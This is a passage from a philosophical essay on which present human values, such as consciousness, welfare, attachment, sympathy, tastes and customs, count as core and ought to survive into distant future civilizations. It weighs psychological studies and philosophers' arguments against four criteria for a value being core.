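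Refusing to trade a value for other goods can also be part of holding it. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as too important to compare with ordinary goods. They asked 228 people to judge a hospital director who could spend a million dollars either on saving a five-year-old boy who needed a liver transplant or on equipment and salaries. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's outrage averaged 1.5 when he quickly chose the boy, 3.4 when he chose the boy after long thought, and 5.7 when he chose the hospital after long thought. When he instead had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver, people were less outraged if he took his time.

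People seem to think that anyone who seriously considers putting a price on a child has already failed the child. A mother who asked several buyers what they would pay for her son would be a bad mother even if she turned them all down. Similarly, someone willing to name a price for a friend arguably isn't that person's friend. This helps explain why love and friendship seem so deep when we measure depth by what people refuse to sell.

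However, communities and eras differ in what they refuse to sell. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked students from campus political groups about buying votes, body parts, adoption rights and other things that Americans could not legally buy. Conservatives, liberals and socialists were outraged, while libertarians hardly minded. One of the forbidden deals, paying someone else to do one's compulsory military service, was legal for part of the American Civil War, and slaveholders in Virginia in 1700 routinely put prices on children.

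Refusals can also be less firm than they sound. *Thinking the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a violation of a sacred value when someone redescribes it as a routine trade-off or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. But *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* (Tanner and Medin, 2004) found that people with strong protected values about the environment were not swayed by whether a problem was presented positively or negatively, whereas people with few such values were. The two results are compatible because people can resist a change of emphasis more easily than a new description of what they are being asked to give up.

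Even a completely firm refusal would be limited evidence about descendants, because it concerns the person's own actions. If a woman won't take part in destroying a forest, we still don't know how bad it would be if a forest disappeared long after her death through nobody's fault.

### Which changes make someone a different person

Perhaps the deepest values are those without which someone would no longer be the same person. Strohminger and Nichols (2014) asked people to imagine meeting someone they had known at 25 and not seen for forty years. Mitchell-Yellin reports that people were most likely to judge the acquaintance a different person if his moral traits had changed, for instance if he could no longer tell right from wrong or had become insensitive to others' suffering. Changes in memory, preferences, perception or other aspects of personality had less effect.

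The same researchers later found a similar pattern in judgments about people with dementia. Patients with frontotemporal dementia, which mainly affects moral traits, seemed more changed than patients with Alzheimer's disease, which mainly affects memory. Prinz and Nichols (2017) found the pattern again when people thought about changes in themselves, and when the person who changed morally had chosen to do so. Nichols has clarified that these judgments concern what someone is like, and not necessarily whether he is literally the same individual.

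Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people tend to assume everyone has a "true self" that is morally good, so these experiments may not show that kindness and a sense of right and wrong are the deepest things in us. People are more inclined to think a man's true self has come out when he changes from a neglectful father into a devoted one than when the reverse happens. These judgments also depend on people's own moral views, so where liberals and conservatives disagree about whether some behaviour is good, each side tends to see the true self in the behaviour it approves of.

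This weakens the evidence, because people may call a trait essential partly because they admire it. Suppose a man has been cruel for forty years and then becomes kind. If strength and persistence made a trait deep, he would have lost a deep trait, but many observers will say that he has finally become himself. In a related study, Kevin Tobia (2015) found that people were more likely to think someone had become a different person after he changed for the worse than after he changed for the better. The neighbours of a slaveholder who freed his slaves in 1700 might well have said that he was not himself, while we would say that his better nature had won.

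So we can't use these judgments as independent support for our moral values, since those values helped produce them. But people aren't just calling every bad change a change of identity. They think losing one's memory, though a terrible misfortune, changes who someone is less than losing one's conscience does.

### One constant aim behind changing values

We could also find people's deepest motive and learn almost nothing about what should survive. The economist Robin Hanson raises this possibility in *Old Folks See Culture Change*. He notes that people fear losing their deep values more than their memories or abilities. Experience may repair a memory, but someone whose deep values have changed won't want to change them back. Yet communities copy new values from prestigious people with little hesitation. In his lifetime, Hanson has seen religion, patriotism and militarism decline, parents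 devote more attention to their children, and homosexuality become far more acceptable.

If people choose to adopt their culture's new values, that is a puzzle for standard decision theory, in which new information changes an agent's beliefs but never her basic preferences. Hanson accepts the theory, so he reasons that these values must really be subgoals, which people change to serve some deeper aim that stays the same. One candidate is the wish to be respected by their associates. People would then adopt whatever values earn respect, which are usually those that prestigious people promote.

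If gaining respect is our deepest aim, almost any drift in values would be consistent with it. Suppose the respect a woman receives depends on how many of her associates share her values. If 60 percent of them admire soldiers and the rest admire pacifists, she gains by admiring soldiers. Everyone else has the same incentive, so eventually they all admire soldiers. If most people admire pacifists at first, everyone ends up admiring pacifists. People get as much respect in one society as in the other, and they would get as much in a society that admired slaveholders. Hanson recognizes that the wish for respect can't guide a whole community's choices, and he suspects that few people would embrace it as their deepest aim.

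The argument fails at several points. Decision theory describes how an agent with stable preferences would choose, but it doesn't show that humans are such agents. A commenter on Hanson's post similarly objects that values and beliefs are only rough ideas we use to predict behaviour. Values also often fade between generations without anyone choosing to give them up. Hanson's puzzle is mainly about people like him, who are old enough to remember the earlier values and have to decide what to do about the new ones.

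Even when people do choose, respect is unlikely to be their only deep aim. The people in Ko and colleagues' study put family first, not status. Hanson could reply that people seeking respect would claim to be devoted to their families. But some people stick to their values even when they lose respect for doing so. For example, an employee might report her company's fraud and lose every friend she had there. We could say that she wants the respect of some other group, posterity or God. If we can invent an audience for every act, though, no behaviour could count against the theory, and it would no longer explain why she reported the fraud while her colleagues kept quiet.

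A value adopted to win respect can also outlast that purpose, just as someone who saves money out of prudence may come to value thrift for its own sake. A boy who became a vegetarian to impress a girl may still refuse meat forty years after losing touch with her.

Finally, suppose Hanson were right that the desire for our associates' respect motivates us most deeply. A woman with this desire wants something from people who are alive now. The desire gives her no stake in whether strangers in three thousand years respect one another, so their values can't fulfil or frustrate it. It is therefore misleading to call the drift in their values faithful to hers. If she does care what happens to them, it is because of some other value, and we should ask about that value instead.

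Hanson himself doesn't welcome drift. He thinks most possible cultures would be harsh and dysfunctional, and he worries that ours is moving among them without knowing where it is going. If other deep aims drive some of the changes he describes, those aims may be more informative than respect. For example, parents who give their children more attention than they received may share their own parents' aim of giving their children a good life, but have different ideas about how to achieve it.

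### Deep motives we would rather lose

The main objection to the criterion is that some of our worst motives are deep. An addict may give up a job, savings and a marriage for a drug, and the craving may last for decades. The wish for status is on the list of seven evolved motives, and people can pursue status until they die. Favouritism toward one's own group starts early. In experiments by Yarrow Dunham and colleagues, five-year-olds preferred children who had been given the same colour of T-shirt as they had. Such favouritism makes hatred of other groups easier to stir up, though it is not itself hatred.

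One response is to look at where these motives come from. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection shaped some of our values but doesn't track moral truth, so we aren't justified in holding those values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the reasoning with a thought experiment. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have good grounds for it.

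Global versions of the argument target all moral values, while local versions target particular ones, such as egoism, the desire for retribution or the belief that humans matter more than other animals. A local argument against hostility to outsiders is easy to construct. Our ancestors may have survived by sticking together against rival bands, which would have made them suspicious of strangers whether or not the strangers deserved it.

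It is hard to stop the argument there. In discussing which values to give AI systems, Dale and Saad describe an AI that learns to reject bias in favour of humans because it comes from tribal instincts. The AI might then also reject warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family, which may have similar origins. People who rely on debunking arguments face the same danger. They treat an evolved origin, one of the four signs of depth, as a reason for suspicion. Applied consistently, that reasoning would count against a mother's love as much as against her distrust of foreigners.

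Debunking also has less force against values that don't claim to track an independent truth, such as a mother's love. If core values are those that present people would care about after reflection, then learning where a value came from matters only if it would change their minds. A man who learns that his dislike of immigrants comes from ancient feuds may be embarrassed into giving it up, but his wife is unlikely to love their daughter less after reading about the evolution of parental care. Both feelings may have equally deep roots, so depth doesn't explain why he might give up his dislike while she keeps loving their daughter.

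### What a deep value costs to lose

A defender of the criterion can accept all this and claim only that depth shows how much losing a value would hurt people, not whether the value deserves to last. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament set aside £20 million to compensate the slaveholders and nothing for the people they had enslaved. The slaveholders were strongly attached to their property, and ending slavery against their will was expensive, but neither fact was a good reason to keep it.

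It is still useful to know how much losing a value harms people, especially if we separate the harm of giving it up from the harm of living without it. Only people who already have a value can suffer from giving it up. If the inhabitants of the habitats had abolished family life in a single generation, parents would have grieved, hidden their children and fought the staff who came to collect them. If the change had taken a thousand years, there might have been no grief. But if self-determination theory is right about relatedness, the lack of close ties would harm every new generation, including people who had never known anything else.

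A deep motive doesn't usually disappear just because customs change. If people with unaltered human brains form no lasting attachments in the habitats, something is probably preventing them, such as a rule that moves a child to a new ward whenever she grows fond of a carer. We should then suspect that they are suffering, even if they say they are content. But if their ancestors had altered the brain so that nobody needed attachment, there might be no frustration to find, and measuring how deeply we need attachment would no longer help us decide whether they had lost anything.

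## Consciousness, welfare, relationships, tastes and customs put to the criteria

The four criteria should help show which losses in the orbital habitats matter most: flavour, weddings and funerals, lasting attachments, or the experience that the people with devices for brains may lack.

### Consciousness

Philosophers use the term phenomenal consciousness for having experiences that feel like something, such as a toothache or the smell of toast. A thermostat reacts to heat but presumably feels nothing.

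A civilization can lose consciousness in two ways. Its members can stop having experiences, or they can stop caring whether anyone has them. The people in the habitats have clearly stopped caring, since nobody has looked into what the devices do, and some of them may have stopped having experiences too. Either can happen without the other. People who cared about experience above all else might still install empty devices because their science was wrong. Strictly, the four criteria test only the caring. But people care about experience because they think it matters whether anyone is having it, so if the caring is core, we have reason to want both the caring and the experience to survive.

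Consciousness seems to be a precondition for other values rather than one more value beside them. Lee (2025), in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, argues that consciousness is what makes something a welfare subject, something that can be better or worse off. Rust damages a car, but it isn't bad for the car the way mange is bad for a dog. If Lee is right, a promotion or a divorce can't make someone without consciousness better or worse off, however convincingly she celebrates or weeps.

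Yudkowsky's picture of human motivation as a sum of hundreds of terms needs only a small change to show the difference:

V = C × (U₁ + U₂ + U₃ + …)

Each U is now something that is good for a person, such as friendship or music, and C is 1 if she is conscious and 0 if she is not. Losing consciousness therefore reduces the whole sum to zero, whereas losing music removes only one term. Anyone who thinks a rainforest has value even if nobody ever experiences it would add its value outside the brackets.

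People who aren't hedonists can accept this too. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, sets out three ways to defend the claim that welfare requires consciousness. The first and boldest is that only what affects someone's experience can matter to their welfare. The second, which is weaker, is that everything that makes a life go well involves some experience, so that friendship, for instance, does not benefit two people who feel nothing. The third is that a being without consciousness might have some of these goods but would not be the sort of thing that benefits from them. Only the second and third allow that a man can be worse off because his wife deceives him, even if he never finds out.

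Consciousness does very well on reflective centrality. After almost any reasonable process of reflection, parents would still care whether their children experienced anything, and most of their other hopes for their children would lose their point if the children experienced nothing.

Universality is harder to show because nobody has asked people whether they value being conscious. The value questionnaires cover ambition, obedience and the protection of nature but not consciousness, probably because no society has had to choose between consciousness and something else. The best evidence is indirect. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, collected 2,399 online surveys about 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a frog, a dead woman, a robot and God. In each survey, people compared the characters in pairs, either on one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling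 pain, or on a personal judgment, such as which one it would be more painful to harm.

The capacities fell into two groups. Experience included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness, and Agency included self-control, memory and planning. People thought God had a great deal of Agency but little Experience. Their reluctance to harm a character correlated .85 with its Experience and only .26 with its Agency. Their judgments of how much it would deserve punishment for causing a death correlated .22 with Experience and .82 with Agency. So people seem to tie their concern about harming something to its capacity to feel rather than to its intelligence.

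The respondents were mostly white American women with some college education, so the study can't show that people everywhere think this way. Correlations across only 13 characters are also imprecise. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, consider it premature to conclude that people divide mental life into these two parts. The two dimensions may only describe how people tell different beings apart. More importantly here, Experience combines pain and hunger with consciousness in general, so the study doesn't show whether people care about consciousness as such or only about suffering and enjoyment.

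To separate consciousness from welfare, the philosopher David Chalmers imagines beings he calls Vulcans, who consciously see colours and follow arguments but feel no pleasure, pain or emotion. If it would be wrong to kill a Vulcan for convenience, suffering and enjoyment can't be all that matters. But it is not obvious why a being's ability to see colours should oblige us to treat it well. Perhaps the Vulcan's plans matter instead, and an unconscious being might have plans too.

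Several philosophers doubt that consciousness is as important as Lee takes it to be. Bradford (2023), in *Consciousness and Welfare Subjectivity*, argues that many philosophers tacitly assume, without a compelling rationale, that welfare requires consciousness. Levy (2020), in *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious*, thinks that mental states with no felt quality can account for much of a creature's moral standing. Kammerer (2022), in *Ethics Without Sentience*, argues that if materialism is true, phenomenal consciousness is probably not especially significant.

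If experience is nothing more than certain kinds of processing in the brain, there may be no sharp fact about which kinds count, just as there is no sharp fact about how many houses make a village. It would be odd if almost all value depended on such a boundary. People also value experience partly because it seems special from the inside, and a materialist has reason to distrust that impression. Leonard Dung has defended the usual view against these arguments, and Kammerer replied in *Sentientism still under threat* (2024).

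The argument about vagueness seems weaker, because death has no perfectly sharp boundary either, and it still matters whether someone is dead. The argument about introspection is more troubling, because people who understood experience better might care about it less. They would probably then care about something close to it, such as whether the devices support hopes and fears in some broader sense. The people in the habitats have not looked into that either.

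The painless-loss question has a clear answer for consciousness. A mother offered a future in which her body goes on working, joking and putting the children to bed with no experience at all will almost certainly refuse, since for her this hardly differs from dying tonight. The follow-up question is whether she would object if her descendants lacked consciousness but were content without it. If contentment is a feeling, the question makes no sense, because nobody would be there to feel it. An unconscious descendant might still report being content, but we would have no reason to believe the report.

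Motivational depth is less helpful for judging whether consciousness is a core value. People give up consciousness every night, and some Buddhist traditions prize a meditative state in which perception and feeling stop, but in both cases people expect it to return. People who lose consciousness permanently cannot miss it, so a study of frustrated needs could not detect its absence. Consciousness still looks core, mainly because so much else depends on it.

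### Welfare

Even if only conscious beings can fare well or badly, we still need to know what faring well is. Hedonists think only pleasure and freedom from pain are good for a person in themselves. Desire-satisfaction theorists think a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for a person even if she doesn't want or enjoy them.

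A hedonist would judge the habitats by how much the people there enjoy themselves, and might approve of them. A desire theorist would say that people who don't want lasting attachments aren't deprived by lacking them. An objective-list theorist would consider their lack of close friends a serious loss, whatever they said about it.

Welfare does well on all four criteria when its content is left unspecified. It is hard to stop caring, on reflection, whether lives go well, and much else rests on that concern, including medicine and the ban on torture. Most people would object if their descendants became indifferent to misery, even by choice. Benevolence ranked first in the international surveys, and people go to great lengths for their families' welfare. But welfare does well partly because it is stated so abstractly. A cruel schoolmaster can agree that welfare matters and still insist that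 beatings are good for boys. We need to know whether a more specific account would do as well.

The best-known test of hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Scientists offer to stimulate your brain so you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank. Others can plug in too, so nobody needs you outside. If pleasure were all that mattered, you should plug in for life. Nozick expected people to refuse, and most do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, philosophers long treated the thought experiment as a decisive argument against hedonism.

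De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, suspected that people were just attached to the lives they already had, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. So he reversed the case by asking students to imagine that their whole lives had taken place in a machine and that a stranger was offering to unplug them. He told some nothing about their real lives, some that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and some that they were really millionaire artists in Monaco.

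Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine, and he must now choose one for good. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that this Boris would enjoy himself far more in the machine, and gave 81 people a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way. The table combines these results, including the figures for De Brigard's students that The Chronicle of Higher Education reported.

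| Choice | Researcher | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original case | Weijers | 84% |
| Leave the machine, real life unknown | De Brigard | 54% |
| Leave the machine for prison | De Brigard | 13% |
| Leave the machine for wealth in Monaco | De Brigard | 50% |
| Boris, much happier in the machine | Weijers | 45% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | Rowland | 90% |

De Brigard concluded that refusing to plug in is no evidence that people value reality, and he restated this view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025). His results suggest some status quo bias, since only half the students chose to leave even when offered a fortune in Monaco. But his groups were small, with 24 students in the prison case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the 13 percent figure, which makes the reversal look more dramatic than it was. Basil Smith also objects that the original and reversed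 cases treat people's relationships differently. Weijers accepts that this difference may exaggerate the bias but doesn't think it explains all of it.

Together, the results suggest that many people value contact with reality but would give it up for enough pleasure. That would explain why nine in ten chose reality for Boris when it was no less enjoyable, but fewer than half did when he would lose most of his enjoyment. Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, a serious mistake according to the encyclopedia. He replies that only one of the 73 people who chose reality said they did so because it made no difference. A better objection is that even someone who is 95 percent sure that hedonism is true should choose reality when it is no less enjoyable, because a small doubt is enough to break a tie.

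Shelly Kagan gives a similar example without any technology. A businessman dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they were all deceiving him for their own gain. Most people think his life went worse than that of a man with the same experiences whose family really loved him.

Desire theorists can explain this easily, because the businessman wanted real love and didn't get it. They have more trouble with descendants whose desires have changed. If everyone came to want only life in a tank, a desire theorist would have to call the tanks a success. Supporters of an objective list avoid that result, but they have to justify each item to people who don't want it.

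All three groups can still agree about many lives. A woman in constant pain, who gets nothing she wants and has no friends, is doing badly. Someone who enjoys her days, gets most of what she wants and has people who love her is doing well. This shared standard is specific enough that a future could fail it, and most people would accept it. So welfare is core, although the groups still disagree about many cases, including the experience machine and, to some extent, the habitats. The value also has to cover everyone who can fare well or badly, because even a slaveholder of 1700 cared about welfare, though mainly his own family's.

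### Relationships

Some of the students who refused Nozick's experience machine told Weijers that they had responsibilities to others, even though nobody needs them in the thought experiment. They may have misunderstood the question or been unable to separate how their own lives go from their ties to particular people.

A mother's love for her son is an attachment to a particular person. Sympathy, such as a nurse's wish to ease a stranger's pain, is concern for how others feel, whoever they are. Marriage is one form that attachment now takes, with its own laws and ceremonies. The habitats could lose attachment, sympathy or marriage and keep the other two.

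Marriage does worst on the criteria. Nearly every society has had it, but its forms differ enormously. Most societies in the ethnographic record have allowed a man several wives. Among the Mosuo of south-west China, couples traditionally live apart, each in their own mother's household, and a woman's brothers help to raise her children. Most married people would mind losing each other far more than losing their legal status. Marriage has also improved by changing. In England, for example, a wife's money and goods no longer become her husband's, as they generally did in 1700.

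Attachment meets the criteria much better. Parents' love for their children passes the painless-loss question more clearly than almost anything else, and most societies approve of looking after one's relatives. Israeli kibbutzim provide some evidence of how deep this attachment is. Many once had children sleep in communal houses with trained carers, partly to weaken the hold of the family. Parents still saw their children every day, but nearly all the kibbutzim had given up the practice by the end of the 1990s. Although money and politics played a part, the wish to have one's own children at home evidently survived the attempt to weaken family ties.

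Frankfurt and Kirwin disagree about why the people we love are valuable, but on either view a future without attachment would lack something important. Frankfurt thinks his children are valuable to him because he loves them. Kirwin (2023), in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, thinks he has this the wrong way round. In her view, a human being is typically a wondrous source of value, and a parent is especially well placed to see it in a particular child. Other people's children seem less special because we are less well placed to see their value. If Frankfurt is right, a child in the habitats never becomes precious to anyone in the way a loved child does. On Kirwin's view, the child is already precious, but the carers rotate before any of them can fully see it.

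Sympathy meets some of the criteria less securely. People's concern for strangers is weaker and more variable than their concern for relatives, and Huckleberry Finn might have been glad to lose his sympathy for Jim. But sympathy survives reflection well, and it protects people whom nobody nearby loves. Parental love is not enough to protect them, since a gangster can adore his own daughter and have other people's daughters killed, and many parents in slaveholding Virginia were devoted to their children.

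A society with sympathy but no attachments would be safer than one with attachments but no sympathy for outsiders, but it would still lack something. If a husband cared about his wife no more than about any other woman in pain, she would have good reason to feel unloved.

Minds very different from ours might find sympathy easier to keep than attachment. Suppose our descendants can copy themselves, and a woman wakes to find five copies of her husband, each of whom remembers their wedding. She can't treat any of them as irreplaceable in quite the old way, though she might come to love them separately as their lives diverge. If minds merged every evening and divided differently every morning, there would be no lasting individuals to love. Sympathy requires only that others can feel and that their feelings matter to us, so even a mind made from a thousand former people could pity an injured fox.

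Sympathy is therefore core for any civilization in which someone can suffer. Attachment is core at least where minds last as separate individuals. Where they don't, it may be unclear from present people's values whether attachment is core, because those values developed among creatures who could not merge or divide.

### Tastes

Someone who prefers vanilla ice cream and someone who prefers peanut-butter-cup have nothing to settle, but it would be bizarre to say the same about two people who disagree over slavery. The usual explanation is that a flavour's value comes from the eater's preferences. The philosopher Mark Schroeder gives the similar example of Ronnie, who has a reason to go to a party because he loves dancing, and Bradley, who has a reason to stay away because he hates it. On this view, descendants who want to eat only paste lose nothing by doing so.

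Kirwin thinks the value of a flavour could be real, and that people differ because each can see only part of what is there. She imagines several people walking into a professor's study. The janitor sees a banana skin among the waste paper, a botanist sees rare orchids on the windowsill, and a detective sees a possible crime scene. None of them is mistaken. Similarly, one person's upbringing and senses may equip her to appreciate the blues, and another's may equip him to appreciate classical music. Vanilla and peanut-butter-cup can both be good in different ways, and neither has to be better. Someone who dislikes peanut-butter-cup is missing something, but she isn't mistaken, just as a colour-blind person isn't wrong about the colours she can't see.

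Kirwin argues that differences in taste don't show that value is unreal, though she doesn't try to prove that it is real. But if her account is right, a change of taste can be a loss even when nobody minds it. When she came to like Rothko's paintings, she felt she was seeing something that had always been there. In her twenties she enjoyed foreign art-house films, but now she mostly watches crime series, and she thinks she has lost an ability. She knows what she is missing because she remembers those films. The people in the habitats don't remember enjoying food, so they could be blind to its value without suspecting it.

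A single taste, such as a fondness for coffee, does poorly on all the criteria except perhaps robustness. Hardly any other values depend on it, most people would not mind losing it, many societies have done without coffee, and few people would make great sacrifices for it.

Enjoying food at all is a stronger candidate for a core value. Nearly every society prepares food with more care than nutrition requires, and many people who lost their sense of smell to COVID-19 were surprised by how much it distressed them. But food is only one source of enjoyment, and if the people in the habitats still love music, sunlight and mathematics, their loss of flavour is a pity rather than a disaster. Particular tastes are peripheral as long as people can still enjoy some things for their own sake.

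### Customs

People often defend customs much harder than tastes, even though a custom may look like a taste that a whole community shares. From 1885 to 1951, Canada banned the potlatch, a ceremonial feast of the Pacific coast at which the hosts give away property. First Nations people went on holding potlatches in secret, and some went to prison for it. Their resistance shows that a custom can matter to people in a way that a flavour rarely does. But much of the wrong lay in the use of force, so it doesn't follow that the world would be worse if their descendants freely gave up the ceremony.

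The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in "Rescuing Conservatism" that we have reason to preserve something valuable that already exists, even if we could replace it with something a little better. A museum director who would burn a good painting to get a slightly finer one cares about the amount of value in the building rather than about the painting. People can also treasure things because of their own history with them, as Cohen treasured an eraser he had owned for decades.

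Cohen's claim is more modest than the rule that every present value must survive. The reason to preserve something can be outweighed, and it applies only to things that have value. Cohen was a socialist who did not want to conserve injustice, so his argument does not support a slaveholder's defense of slavery.

Cohen's argument also gives limited help in judging distant descendants, because it supports looking after whatever people have inherited and doesn't single out the customs of the 21st century. If people stop singing today's folk songs in 2400, the last singers will lose something they had reason to keep. By the year 5000, people may have other songs and the same reason to keep those.

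Samuel Scheffler thinks that valuing something involves wanting it to last, and that it would be very strange to value many things while seeing no reason to preserve any of them. In one of his thought experiments, you learn that you will live a normal lifespan but that everyone else will die thirty days after you do. Most people find this appalling, both because of the deaths and because much of what they are doing now would seem to lose its point. Westerink's thesis, *Motivating future-oriented actions* (2020), defends Scheffler's main claims with some amendments and adds that the survival of humanity lets us satisfy a desire to sustain what we value beyond our own lives.

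Traditions are one of the main ways to do this. A woman who teaches her grandson a lullaby she learned from her own grandmother is looking after something she inherited and hopes will outlast her. Scheffler thinks modern people have fewer clear ties to their ancestors and successors than members of traditional societies had. If he is right, losing the remaining traditions could make it harder for people to feel part of anything that lasts longer than their own lives.

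No single tradition has to last forever. Suppose each generation drops a tenth of the customs it inherits and invents as many new ones. After three thousand years, or about 120 generations, roughly three in a million of today's customs would still be in use (0.9¹²⁰). Yet every generation would have kept nine-tenths of its parents' customs, and nobody would have lived without customs.

Even if a future civilization could do without any particular custom, it might still need some customs, just as a person can skip any particular meal but not every meal. Having some customs also meets the criteria much better than any particular custom does. Nearly every known society marks deaths in some way. Customs help children learn what adults take seriously, and they give mourners something to do. Many people would be sorry if their descendants held no ceremonies, even if they don't mind which ones they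 hold.

Part of this support is instrumental, and other arrangements might teach children and comfort mourners equally well. Having some customs is therefore less clearly core than sympathy or attachment. If the people in the habitats dropped weddings and funerals without replacing them, they probably lost something core, but they could make up for much of it by loving one another.

### Boredom and human capabilities

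Yudkowsky once listed the most important human qualities as sympathy, consciousness and, more surprisingly, boredom, though he called making such a list a fool's errand. He thinks that losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value, but that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these three.

He uses "boredom" to mean a lasting preference for novelty at a middle level. We should get bored with playing one level of a video game for ever, even if the colours change slightly each time. We shouldn't get bored with breathing, which is too basic to vary, or with learning from evidence and caring about other minds, which leave room for endless variety. A civilization without boredom might find the most exciting video game level ever designed and play nothing else.

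One of his critics replied that novelty is merely useful. Any intelligent agent has to explore, because otherwise it gets stuck doing something second-rate, so boredom will arise without anyone trying to preserve it. This is partly right, but useful exploration comes to an end. Suppose an agent's best known activity is worth 10 units a day. It can spend a day searching instead, with a chance p of finding something worth d units more on every later day. With T days left, searching pays only if

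p × d × T > 10.

If the agent has a 1 percent chance of gaining 1 unit a day, it should search as long as more than 1,000 days remain. Once it has found nearly everything good, the chance might be one in a million, and searching would be worthwhile only if more than ten million days, or about 27,000 years, remained. With less time than that, the agent should repeat its best activity until the end.

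Yudkowsky concludes that people value novelty for its own sake, even though the preference first evolved because exploring was useful. We can test this with the kind of assurance we gave the father who was asked to stop loving his children. Suppose unconscious machines do all the searching and have found the best possible game. Many people would still hate the idea of playing it forever, though perhaps partly because they imagine getting bored, which the players never would.

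Boredom is still a weaker candidate than the other two. Stimulation came near the bottom of the international rankings, and many people would gladly lose their capacity for boredom until they heard about the game. Readers also suggested that Yudkowsky was describing his own temperament, since plenty of people are happy with the same work and the same games for years. He answered that such lives only look repetitive from a distance, because these people don't eat the same meal or watch the same film every time. That seems fair, but it suggests that fairly little variety is enough, and gradually changing tastes and customs would provide it.

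Martha Nussbaum proposes a longer list of ten central capabilities that a just society should secure for everyone: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; concern for other species; play; and control over one's environment. A capability is something a person is able to do, whether or not they do it. For example, someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but still has the capability to eat.

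Nussbaum includes concern for other people under affiliation and attachment to particular people under emotions. Yudkowsky's short list includes sympathy but doesn't list attachment separately. It also includes consciousness, which Nussbaum can take for granted in the people she writes about. Her list is more useful for descendants who resemble us, but his suits very strange minds better, since bodily health, which she includes, may mean little to a mind without a body. If the people in the habitats can taste food and choose paste, they have changed their habits, but if none of them could form an attachment even if they wanted to, they have lost a capability.

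The table gives a verdict on each candidate, with relationships divided into three.

| Candidate | Reflective centrality | Higher-order caring | Universality | Motivational depth | Verdict and main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Very high | High | Little direct evidence | Hard to measure | Core, because most other goods depend on it |
| Welfare | Very high | High | High | High | Core, because people agree about clearly good and bad lives even where theories differ |
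| Attachment to particular people | High | Very high | High | Very high | Core, at least for minds that last as separate individuals |
| Sympathy | High | Usually high | Weaker for strangers | Varies | Core, because it protects those whom nobody nearby loves |
| Marriage | Low | Varies | High, but in very different forms | Varies | Peripheral, because attachment can take other forms |
| Tastes | Low | Usually low | Low for most single tastes | Usually low | Peripheral, as long as people can still enjoy some things |
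| Customs | Low for one custom, higher for having some | Varies | Low for one custom, high for having some | Sometimes high | Any single custom is peripheral, but having some is probably core |

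## Where the criteria disagree and how to judge a whole civilization

Love for particular people does well on all four criteria, so it is core however we combine them. Most values do well on some criteria and badly on others, so whether they are core depends on how we combine the criteria.

### Favouritism, sentient beings and children

The study of 60 societies and the experiments with coloured T-shirts suggested that favouring one's own group is widespread and deep. But people often reject this favouritism when they notice it in themselves. A manager who realizes he has mostly promoted people from his home town will probably be embarrassed and may start covering the names on applications.

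It is less clear how much favouritism would survive longer reflection. The forum post *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* uses Yudkowsky's term for idealized values, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). It argues that most people, including most of those we call evil, would end up wanting a world full of flourishing people. Autocrats do many terrible things to keep power, and would have little reason to if nobody could overthrow them. One commenter replied that many people enjoy having an outgroup to treat cruelly, and that a zealot might want sinners to suffer even after losing his faith. Another pointed out that cruelty could be a normal part of human nature and still reliably disappear on reflection. All of this is guesswork, since nobody in the discussion had data on what people value after long reflection.

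Concern for all sentient beings, meaning everything that can feel, does badly on the criteria that favouritism does well on. Few societies have held this value, and most people who say they care about animals do little for them. But it is easy to defend on reflection. Someone who would be horrified to see a dog spend its life in a crate too narrow to turn round in has trouble explaining why a pig is different. Moorhouse and MacAskill write in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that farming causes tens of billions of animals to live in misery every year, and that this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing so far.

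They also think that if there are ever large numbers of digital beings, these will probably far outnumber biological ones. If those beings can feel, a value that few societies have held could matter more than almost any other. We couldn't predict this from universality or motivational depth, because they measure what has mattered to people up to now.

Care for one's own children passes all four tests, a little surprisingly, since it is a kind of favouritism. A father who pays for his daughter's piano lessons could have spent the money on vaccines for other people's children. Parental favouritism works fairly well when everyone practises it, because nearly every child then has someone who puts her first. But when every group favours its own members, people in small or poor groups lose out. By the same reasoning, the father would be wrong to bribe a school to take his daughter instead of a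 better candidate.

A commenter on the Putin post suggests another difference, between things people want only while they enjoy them and things they want even when they don't. People stop watching a film that bores them, but parents look after a sick child through nights they don't enjoy. The commenter suspects that power over others is more like the film, so a sadist who began to feel awful whenever he humiliated someone would probably stop. That may be true of sadists, but it doesn't cover all group favouritism, since soldiers have fought for their own side through years of misery.

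### Whether agreement counts more than once

All four criteria classify care for children as core, but their agreement adds little evidence if they all rely on the same information.

Suppose each criterion is right 80 percent of the time, so that a core value is four times as likely to pass as a peripheral one, and that we start at even odds that a value is core. If the criteria make their mistakes independently, four passes raise the odds to 4⁴, or 256 to 1, a probability of 99.6 percent. If all four depend on the same underlying fact, four passes give no more evidence than one, and the probability is 80 percent.

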